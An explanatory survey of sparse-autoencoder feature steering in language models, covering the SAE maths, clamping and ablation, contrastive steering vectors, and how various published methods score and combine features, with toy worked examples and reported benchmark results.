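# Sparse feature steering: do combinations of features reveal how language models work?

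## What are sparse features, and how does one steer a model with them?

Sparse feature steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal activity while it runs. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something nameable, such as a particular bridge, a bug in a program or text in Portuguese. A researcher can raise or lower a feature and see how the output changes.

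Sparse feature steering grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network. Researchers also change several features together, as a feature set. When this changes the model's behaviour as intended, some of them treat the set as a clue to how the model produces that behaviour on its own. To judge that inference, one needs to know what a feature is and what steering does to a model.

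### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the field the picture of them that it still uses. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that the model has learned for that token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), slightly simplified:

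rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately. Whatever one layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. A researcher can steer the model just by adding a vector to the stream at a middle layer, because the vector reaches later layers in the same way as the model's own contributions.

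Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to interpret. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to stand for anything.

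The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments with tiny networks and synthetic data in which the researchers knew the true features beforehand. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours. Two dimensions hold red and blue, and purple is the point (1, 1), a third feature without its own dimension. That point is ambiguous because it could also mean that red and blue are both present. Rarity matters because if colours seldom occur together, the point is more likely to mean purple.

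Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on either of two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even when nothing is in superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Researchers who train an SAE are betting that superposition causes much of the ambiguity, and that the hidden features are directions they can recover.

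### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector h from the language model and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary, the feature's activation zᵢ:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + βᵢ)

Here wᵢ and βᵢ are learned weights and a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder goes the other way. Each feature has a decoder direction dᵢ, a vector as long as h, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the activations:

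ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The reconstruction ĥ never matches h perfectly. The difference, e = h − ĥ, is called the error term, and adding it to ĥ gives exactly h.

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training makes the following quantity small over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises every feature that fires, so the SAE learns to use few of them. Without this second penalty, the task would have no unique solution, because the dictionary has far more entries than h has coordinates, so infinitely many combinations of entries would add up to the same vector. More recent SAEs often enforce sparsity with an explicit rule for which activations to keep. A JumpReLU encoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, and a Top-k encoder keeps only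 the k largest.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in the error term, which no feature describes.

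The SAE's training loss does not depend on the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the SAE learns only to copy activations, so the effects of its features on the output can serve as an independent check. It also means that a feature need not have any effect on the output.

### Adding, clamping and ablation

Suppose a researcher has picked a feature with decoder direction d, and that its activation on the current token is z. The simplest intervention is to add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

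h′ = h + a·d

The number a is the steering strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a value c, whatever it would have been. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure that Templeton and colleagues introduced: encode h, keep the error term aside, replace z with c, decode, and add the error term back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

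h′ = h + (c − z)·d

Ablating a feature means clamping it to c = 0, which gives h′ = h − z·d. To clamp a set of features, one adds up the changes for each feature in the set.

A made-up example with two dimensions and three features shows the differences. Let feature 1 (food) have the direction (1, 0), feature 2 (praise) the direction (0, 1) and feature 3 (complaint) the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same vectors as weights, with a bias of −0.5 each, and let the decoder bias be zero. Text A gives h = (4, 1). The encoder computes 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for food, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for praise, and a negative number, hence 0, for complaint. The reconstruction is (3.5, 0.5) and the error term (0.5, 0.5). Text B gives h = (1, 3.5), with food at 0.5, praise at 3 and the same error term. Now somebody steers with the praise feature:

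| Intervention on "praise" | Text A, z = 0.5 | Text B, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | (1, 3.5) |
| Add, a = 2 | (4, 3) | (1, 5.5) |
| Clamp, c = 2 | (4, 2.5) | (1, 2.5) |
| Ablate, c = 0 | (4, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |

Adding shifts both texts by the same amount and leaves text B with far more praise than text A. Clamping sets both to the same level, which reduces the praise in text B. When a feature is inactive (z = 0), adding and clamping have the same effect. If the researcher had left out the error term and fed only the reconstruction back into the model, clamping text A would have given (3.5, 2), and part of the change would have been unrelated to praise.

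The complaint feature behaves less neatly. Adding 2 units of its direction to text A gives (2.8, −0.6). Encoding this vector again shows that food has dropped from 3.5 to 2.3, praise has dropped to zero, and complaint is still inactive. The complaint direction overlaps with the other two, so the whole addition went into cancelling those features. Overlaps are much smaller in a real model because it has thousands of dimensions, but it also has many more features that can overlap.

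Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation that a feature reached on the SAE's training data, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to raw values between 100 and 575. In each case, it matters whether the value lies within the feature's natural range, the range of activations it takes on ordinary, unedited text. Steering values often lie outside this range, and negative values always do, since the encoder never produces them. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside the observed range to get interesting results, and at around a hundred times the maximum the model produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever. They suspect they needed such extreme values because they were changing one feature at a time, whereas on ordinary text a feature probably fires together with several related ones.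 If so, steering a set of features together might produce the same effects at moderate values.

Ablation avoids part of this difficulty, because nearly every feature is zero nearly all the time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one feature fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowers the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect after an apostrophe in English. Ablation also shows that how strongly a feature fires can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output. On two prompts that Templeton and colleagues worked through completely, the correlation between a feature's firing strength and the effect of ablating it was only 0.12.

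### The contrastive ancestor

Researchers were steering models before they had usable SAEs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a method that takes two prompts with opposite properties, for instance love and hate, subtracts the activations of one from those of the other at some layer, and adds the difference to the model's activations on new text. A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to cancel such accidents. In each of their pairs the same multiple-choice question ends once with the answer letter that shows a behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference in the residual stream at that letter:

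v = mean of h over positive examples − mean of h over negative examples

While the model writes its answer, a multiple of v goes into the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours in two chat versions of Llama 2, a model family from Meta. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, hardly changed, scoring 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Adding or subtracting larger multiples of the vector degraded the generated text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another weakness, which text B above illustrates. The same fixed vector is added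 regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present.

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output somehow, so a steering result needs a baseline. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. The equivalent for features is a random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen features.

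The step from this method to SAE features is short. Since h = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e on every text, the mean difference v is itself a sum over features:

v = Σᵢ (mean zᵢ on positive texts − mean zᵢ on negative texts)·dᵢ + the mean difference in e

Contrastive selection computes the brackets and keeps the features for which they are large, using one of several scoring formulas. This drops the small terms and the error term, leaving a list of features that a person can inspect one by one. The shorter list may not steer better, however. Templeton and colleagues compared single features with vectors built from a handful of examples in seven cases. Only the feature steered usefully in five of them, and the two methods did about equally well in the other two. But they chose cases in which the feature was already known to work, and they expected the vectors to match or outperform the features if given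 more examples.

### Labels, and concepts that split

After training, a feature is identified only by its number in a list. To interpret it, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and have a language model write a short description of what they share. They can grade the description by testing how well another model can use it to predict where the feature will fire. These labels are useful but somewhat arbitrary. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature of the small model GPT-2 has two labels. An older labelling model described it as references to the word "Golden" in various contexts, and a newer one described it as mentions of the Golden Gate as a landmark or location. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had attached to their own posts.

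A label of this sort describes only the texts that activate a feature, so the feature's effect on the output may not match the label. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, steered a very small model, Pythia-70M, with 300 randomly chosen features of an ordinary SAE. Only 57 of 900 attempts moved the text towards the labelled concept, and the quality of a label barely predicted success (a correlation of 0.06). They used one fixed strength for all features, which may have been wrong for many of them. But Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, saw a similar gap after tuning the strength. They had AI agents search an SAE for the feature that best matched a given concept. The best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 for activating on the right texts and not on the wrong ones, but 31 for steering. Features chosen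 by human experts scored 99 and 58.

A concept also doesn't necessarily have exactly one feature. As a dictionary grows, a feature of the smaller version tends to break up into several narrower ones, which *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and most other papers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their 1-million dictionary, two in the 4-million one and eleven in the largest. Steering with one of the eleven amplifies only part of the concept. Other concepts have no feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs may still be present in the reconstruction, because several features can specify a thing jointly. In an example from the same paper, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together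 pick out New York City. Splitting and joint specification are both reasons to work with sets of features.

### From Golden Gate Claude to open dictionaries

Feature steering became widely known in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they clamped this feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a version of the model steered this way online for 24 hours. In a sample conversation in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model was asked how to spend ten dollars and recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The software developer Simon Willison reported in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

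The research paper also included examples of more scientific interest. One feature fired on many kinds of programming errors. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model produce an error message, and clamping it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model print the result the code would have had without the bug. Another feature fired on functions that add numbers. Turning it up made the model answer 3 when the code multiplied 1 by 2. These cases were hand-picked, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, calls the early experiments qualitative.

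Claude's weights are not public, and most research since then has used open models with ready-made dictionaries. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models; Tan and colleagues used one of its dictionaries, which has 131,072 features. Llama Scope covers a Llama 3.1 model. The newest large collection is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. It contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with one SAE for every layer. Each SAE has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active per token.

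Throughout this work, it is hard to tell whether a feature that changes a behavior when steered also caused that behavior. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model received a prompt in English and began to mix Chinese into its answer. The Qwen team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared. *Qwen-Scope* describes this as identifying the feature responsible, which may well be right. The evidence is better than in the bridge case, because this feature was already firing, whereas the bridge feature was inactive until it was forced far beyond its natural range. But a feature that only detects Chinese would also fire once the answer contained Chinese characters, even if it played no part in the switch, and steering against a Chinese direction could prevent Chinese output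 whatever had triggered it.

Templeton and colleagues raise a related worry that a feature nobody has steered could respond reliably to something "and then have no function". Steering partly addresses this worry, because a change in output shows that the later layers respond to the feature's direction. Further evidence is needed to show that they rely on the feature, or a set of features, at ordinary strengths to produce the behaviour when nobody is steering.

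## How is a set of features chosen to move outputs from one category to another?

An SAE's dictionary is too long to search by hand, and a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Researchers who want to move outputs from one category to another, for instance from negative to positive reviews, therefore usually start from two groups of texts. They run both groups through the language model, encode the activations with the SAE, and score every feature by how differently it fires in the two groups. Then they discard features that they have reason to distrust, keep the k features with the highest scores, give each one a weight wᵢ, and add the weighted decoder directions to the residual stream:

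h′ = h + a·Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ

The sum runs over the chosen features, and a is again the steering strength. Nearly all the methods below follow this outline, but they differ in how they form the groups and how they measure the difference, so two methods can pick quite different features from the same texts.

### Forming the two groups

In *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) introduced sparse activation steering (SAS), using Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice pairs, which differ only in the final answer letter. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without an instruction, such as translating a sentence into French, to find features for following it. When they used a single wording, the resulting vector hardly worked once the instruction was reworded, so they wrote six versions of each instruction,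 varying the syntax and the language. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) steered towards a topic with ContrastiveSteer, a method that compares up to 200 medical, financial or legal passages with 200 excerpts from Wikipedia.

In all these cases the model only reads the texts, but researchers can also group prompts by what the model does. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SpARE, which uses questions paired with a passage that contradicts what the model has memorised. The model sometimes answers from the passage and sometimes from memory, and SpARE sorts the prompts accordingly. It takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Because every prompt contains such a conflict,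 a difference between the groups is more likely to concern the coming answer, although the questions the model answers from memory may also differ in subject from those it answers from the passage.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, choose features without using paired texts. They have the model answer benchmark questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and look for features that activate more strongly while the model is writing a right answer than a wrong one.

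A scoring rule cannot find features for a distinction that is missing from the groups it compares. One of the CorrSteer tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should always refuse. In one run, steering with the chosen features raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate from 46% to 60% on harmful requests, but also from 2% to 22% on harmless ones. The selection data contained no harmless requests, so scoring could not separate features for refusing harmful requests from features for refusing in general.

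### Encoding before subtracting

Running a finished steering vector through the SAE would be less work. According to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), earlier attempts had mixed results, because only some of the resulting features seemed relevant to the steered behaviour. Bayat and colleagues give two reasons. First, the SAE has learned to encode activations, and the difference between two activations does not resemble an activation. Second, the encoder never outputs a negative number, but the difference between two texts consists partly of features that have decreased.

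In the toy SAE from the previous section, food rises by 3 and praise falls by 2.5 from text B to text A. The difference between the two activation vectors is (3, −2.5), but encoding that vector gives food at 2.5 and praise at zero. The fall in praise is lost. The rise in food is also too small, because the encoder's bias does not cancel as it would if the two texts were encoded separately and one result subtracted from the other.

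### Scoring the features

For a single feature, let m⁺ and m⁻ be its mean activation on the positive and negative texts, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the share of texts in each group on which it fires at all. The obvious score is the difference in means:

s = m⁺ − m⁻

These differences are the bracketed terms in the earlier decomposition of the contrastive steering vector. A feature can score high by firing on many texts or very strongly on a few.

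SAS uses a stricter version. In each group, Bayat and colleagues ignore a feature unless it fires on at least a fraction τ of the texts, and they average only over the texts on which it does fire. They also drop every feature that passes this test in both groups, in order to get rid of features for answer letters and shared syntax. What remains has the score

s = m⁺/p⁺ if only p⁺ reaches τ, or s = −m⁻/p⁻ if only p⁻ does

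This rule favours features that are reliably present in one group, but it uses a sharp cutoff and ignores how strongly a feature fires. With τ = 0.7, it keeps a feature that fires on 72% of the positive texts and 68% of the negative ones, but drops a feature that fires on every text, even if it fires ten times as strongly on the positive ones.

SAIF ignores the strength of firing. Its score is the share of pairs in which adding the instruction switches the feature on:

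s = share of pairs with z > 0 in the positive text and z = 0 in the negative text

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes this as selecting the features with the largest difference in firing frequency, which is approximately right. But a feature that an instruction switches on in 40% of the pairs and off in another 40% scores 0.4, even though it fires equally often in both groups.

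In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) require both kinds of difference. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), keeps a feature only if m⁺ − m⁻ and p⁺ − p⁻ each exceed a separate threshold, and then weights the feature by m⁺ − m⁻. In their main experiments, each threshold was set to keep the top 35% of values. They contrasted safe with unsafe answers, and STA raised the share of attacks that the base version of Gemma 2 9B withstood on one safety test from 62% to 90%. An ordinary contrastive vector of the same length raised it to 86%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 67.6% to 65.1% with STA but rose to 68.5% with the ordinary vector.

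SpARE ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation Z reduces one's uncertainty about the group Y:

s = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits. The score reflects any dependence between a feature's activation and the group. For example, a feature that fires moderately in one group and either weakly or very strongly in the other would score well even if its mean were the same in both. SpARE then uses the sign of m⁺ − m⁻ to decide which of the two behaviours the feature belongs to, but for such a feature the sign would be due to chance.

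A method called SDCV, from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, favours features that fire steadily within each group:

s = |m⁺ − m⁻| / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

Here σ₊ and σ₋ are the feature's standard deviations in the two groups. The paper's text refers to the standard deviation, but the formula divides by variances, which favors features that fire weakly. If all of a feature's activations were ten times as large, the numerator would grow tenfold and the denominator a hundredfold, so the score would fall to a tenth even though the feature separated the groups equally well.

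CorrSteer uses the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation and the correctness y of the answer:

s = Cov(z, y) / √(Var(z)·Var(y))

When there are as many right answers as wrong ones, this equals (m⁺ − m⁻)/2σ, where σ is the feature's standard deviation across all samples, right and wrong. Much like SDCV, it favors steadier features, but it doesn't depend on the feature's scale.

Finally, Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores features by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their firing rates:

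s = H((p⁺ + p⁻)/2) − ½H(p⁺) − ½H(p⁻)

Here H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The score is the mutual information between the group and whether the feature fired, so it does not depend on how strongly the feature fired.

A made-up case shows how far the rules can disagree. Feature A fires on 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones, always at activation 1. Feature B fires on 5% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones, always at activation 40. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and treat them as right and wrong answers for the correlation:

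| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| SAS, τ = 0.7 | 1.0 | dropped |
| SAIF | 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the pairing | 0.05 |
| Difference in frequency (part of STA) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information (SpARE), here equal to Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
| SDCV | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| Correlation (CorrSteer) | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Only the plain difference in means ranks B first. B might be a feature for one striking word that appears in a few enthusiastic reviews. The word is a good sign that a review is positive, but 95% of positive reviews don't contain it. If a researcher adds 2.0 units of B to every text, the feature takes a value it never has on real text, where it is always either 0 or 40. Adding 0.8 of A, by contrast, brings A close to its usual level.

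Most methods choose features with one formula and weight them with another, so a method can rank A first and still give B more weight. CorrSteer weights a feature by its mean activation on successful samples. If it selected both features, A would get a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 2.0. STA would also give B more weight than A once its frequency threshold dropped to 0.05.

### Filters, weights and strength

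*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the plain difference in means and then filters it. Its method, FGAA, removes every feature with an activation density above 1%, because features that fire on many kinds of text tended to dominate the difference without being specific to the task. It also removes features that fire most strongly on the marker at the beginning of each text, because they often left artefacts in the output. Of the remaining features, it keeps those that rose most and those that fell most.

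In the last step of FGAA, Soo and colleagues treat the resulting list as a description of the features they want in the model's output, and they use a linear model trained in earlier work to find a steering vector that should produce them. That linear model predicts how a steering vector changes the SAE's features, so the method already relies on some knowledge of what interventions do. The researchers tuned the number of features to keep and tested FGAA on nine goals, such as angry text or text about weddings, with a language model grading the effect and coherence of each output. FGAA had the highest combined score on eight goals in Gemma 2 2B but on only four in Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary contrastive vectors scored highest on three.

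The methods differ in how they treat features that are more active in the negative group. SAS and FGAA push them down, and SpARE does so within limits. STA, SAIF and ContrastiveSteer only raise features from the positive group. Cho and colleagues tested this directly and found that pushing down features associated with wrong answers either didn't help or did harm. When they did this in many layers at once, accuracy on one question-answering test fell from 75% to 12%. They argue that these features are often inactive on texts the model answers correctly, so subtracting their directions there only adds noise.

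SpARE avoids that particular problem by checking what is there to remove. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer from memory. The method lowers each passage feature by z⁻ and raises each memory feature by z⁺:

z⁻ = min(z, mean activation when the model follows the passage)

z⁺ = max(mean activation when the model follows its memory − z, 0)

At a steering strength of 1, no chosen feature falls below zero, and none ends up above its usual mean unless it started there. In Gemma 2 9B, Zhao and colleagues changed fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers this way. The SpARE experiments also confirm that the error term matters. When the researchers edited the features and passed only the reconstruction to the next layer, without the error term, the model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

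SDCV discards nothing. It multiplies the activations of the k chosen features by a large factor g in every text of both groups, adds the error term back, and only then computes the steering vector. For a difference in means, the result is

v′ = v + (g − 1)·Σᵢ (mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻)·dᵢ

where v is the ordinary contrastive vector and the sum runs over the chosen features. The features that were not selected are still there but count for less. In the experiments with SDCV on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues tried values of g from 10 to 100 and values of k from 50 to 50,000, out of 131,072 features. On six concepts, the modified difference in means beat the ordinary one by 2 to 16 percentage points. They used 50 prompts per concept, so 2 points amount to a single answer, and with so many settings to choose from, some of the gain may be luck.

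Other choices of k are much smaller. SAIF uses 15 features, and CorrSteer uses the best one from each layer. Nobody has derived a value of k from theory, so researchers find it by trial and error.

ContrastiveSteer has no parameter k. Joshi and colleagues set negative differences in means to zero and divide the others by the largest one, so that the scores sᵢ run from 0 to 1, then raise every feature by a·sᵢ. Their only filter excludes features that fire on fewer than 20 of the 200 Wikipedia excerpts, because they consider estimates for such features unreliable. In the worked example above, the filter keeps feature A, which fires on 10% of the reference texts (exactly 20), and excludes feature B, which fires on none. It would also exclude a perfect detector that fired on every medical passage and never on Wikipedia. Bayat and colleagues, by contrast, want features that are rare or absent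 in the other group.

Joshi and colleagues also found a simple way to set the steering strength. Activations differ enormously in scale from one SAE to another. The mean non-zero activation is about 1.8 in their SAE for GPT-2 and about 280 in the one for Gemma 3 1B, so a strength of 5, which works well in GPT-2, does nothing visible in Gemma. They scale the strength in proportion:

a = 5 × (mean non-zero activation in the new SAE) / 1.792

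For Gemma 3 1B, the calibration rule gives a steering strength of 792. The best strength found in a search over many values was 500, but 792 produced 97% of the same gain. In four models, the rule produced 93% to 99% of the gain found by searching, and it needs only one pass over the reference texts.

The gain here is a rise in similarity to the target passages, which is a rather easy standard to meet. A classifier assigned 97% of the steered GPT-2 texts to medicine, compared with 6% of the unsteered ones, and the figures for finance were 100% and 7%. But a sample of the financial output is little more than a string of currency amounts, and only about 8% of the word pairs in the text were distinct in that setting. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their main score measures vocabulary and topic, not coherence.

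One comparison used the same scores to select the top 320 features, but multiplied their existing activations instead of adding to them. The classifier then assigned only 7% of the texts to medicine. Multiplication leaves an inactive feature at zero. Adding to the activations probably worked because it turned on medical features that were inactive on the everyday conversation prompts used in the test.

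### Choosing features jointly

All the rules above score each feature separately, which causes problems when an SAE has split a concept into several similar features. Either all of these features score high and fill the list with near-duplicates, or only one passes the cut-off and the rest are lost. To recover the lost ones, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* proposes adding features whose representations are similar to those already chosen, which improved steering. Avoiding near-duplicates requires the opposite approach, lowering a feature's score when the set already contains a similar one.

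Morise provides a method for choosing the features, called DESSIRT. It describes a collection of texts by the probability that each feature in the dictionary fires. One collection, the anchor, represents the model's state before steering, and another is the target. The distance J between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the scores listed earlier, summed over all features. The task is to find a few features, and weights for them, that bring the anchor as close as possible to the target.

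This requires a prediction of how the firing probabilities would change if one added a vector v = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ to the anchor's activations. Morise multiplies v by the SAE's encoder weights to see which features it would push up or down. He assumes that a feature's probability p follows an S-shaped curve, so for a small push the change is proportional to p(1 − p). A feature that practically never fires on the anchor texts therefore hardly responds in this approximation, however hard one pushes it. Expanding J to second order gives a quadratic function of the weights:

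J(w) ≈ constant + Σᵢ tᵢwᵢ + ½·Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

The number tᵢ measures how quickly J changes when one adds a little of feature i, and a negative value means that the anchor gets closer to the target. Qᵢⱼ measures how the benefit of feature i depends on how much of feature j is already present. When it is positive, the effects of the two features partly overlap.

With tens of thousands of features, nobody can try every combination, so the algorithm builds the set greedily. At each step it takes the features chosen so far at their best weights and calculates two numbers for every remaining candidate j. One is the slope that is left, eⱼ = tⱼ + Σᵢ Qⱼᵢwᵢ, where the sum runs over the chosen features. The other is the curvature qⱼ that remains once the chosen features have readjusted their weights. Adding the candidate would lower J by

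eⱼ² / 2qⱼ

The algorithm adds the candidate with the largest reduction, recomputes all the weights, and repeats.

For example, suppose three features have t = −1.0, −0.9 and −0.6. Each Qᵢᵢ is 1, Q₁₂ is 0.9 because features 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, and the other entries are zero. Alone, the features would lower J by 0.5, 0.405 and 0.18, so a top-2 list would consist of features 1 and 2. The greedy method also starts with feature 1, at a weight of 1. The slope of feature 2 is then −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so adding it would not lower J any further. The method adds feature 3 instead, which still lowers J by the full 0.18.

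When the remaining curvature is very small, the formula gives an enormous weight, and when it is negative, there is no best weight. Morise therefore computes a second quadratic function, which estimates how far a candidate would move the model away from a collection of general text, and rejects candidates whose estimate exceeds a fixed limit.

To test the method, Morise had a model write one question about a given debating topic and tried to control the type of question by steering alone. There were seven types. For each of them, another language model had written sample questions, and 10,000 to 16,000 remained after filtering. The test covered 200 prompts from the same debating collection. A judge model decided which type each output belonged to and graded its form from 0 to 5, and only settings with a high average grade for form counted. These are the shares of outputs of the intended type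 in Gemma 2 9B, with 100 features added at layer 31:

| Type of question | DESSIRT | SDCV | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |

DESSIRT scores higher than SDCV on five types of question, but most of its lead comes from questions about scope. On the other six types, DESSIRT averages 0.949 and SDCV 0.932, a difference of three or four questions in 200. Gaps of this size mean little, because each figure is the best the method achieved over many steering strengths. At layer 20 of the same model, however, SDCV did better on scope, scoring 0.755 to DESSIRT's 0.640, and also on questions about evidence.

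The results for Llama 3.1 8B favour joint selection more clearly. DESSIRT beat SDCV on every type except scope, where it scored 0.495 against 0.725. It scored 0.850 against 0.490 on evidence and 0.895 against 0.570 on alternatives. Asking for the desired type in the prompt worked far better than DESSIRT for questions about causes, with 0.855 against 0.440, but worse for evidence, alternatives and scope. Because DESSIRT and SDCV differ in their scores and weights as well as in the greedy step, comparing them does not isolate how much of the gain comes from taking overlaps into account. Measuring that would require running DESSIRT with the off-diagonal entries of Q set to zero.

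Q is also limited because it depends only on the SAE's encoder and decoder weights and on the firing probabilities in the text collections, not on the rest of the language model. Two features interact in Q if their decoder directions, passed back through the same encoder, affect some of the same features. In Llama 3.1 8B, Morise steered after the 17th of 32 layers, so features could reinforce or cancel each other in the remaining 15 layers in ways that Q cannot represent. For example, two features with unrelated directions might set off the same later computation, but Q would treat them as independent.

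Morise added the vector at a single token and measured the distance to the target collection at four later layers, using a separate SAE for each. At every layer, the distance followed a roughly parabolic curve as the steering strength changed, with its lowest point at a similar strength. This is good evidence that the overall shift persists through the later layers, but the experiment used only the finished vector and did not test the predicted interaction between any two features.

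### From separating texts to changing outputs

A high score under any of the activation-based rules shows that a feature fires differently in the two groups of texts. One could use a set of such features to sort new texts of the same kind into the right groups. The researcher computes these scores from recorded activations before steering anything, so they would be the same even if no later layer used the features.

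Some of the features chosen in this way look incidental. Among the 15 features that He and colleagues selected for translating into French, the 13th still had French words at the top of its list, but the top words for the 14th and 15th had no apparent connection with the instruction. Cho and colleagues ran CorrSteer on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. In 11 of 25 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that correlated most strongly with correct answers was one for semicolons, colons, code syntax or other formatting. When they removed these 11 features and steered with the other 14, which concerned subjects such as medicine and mathematics, they still got 89% of the improvement.

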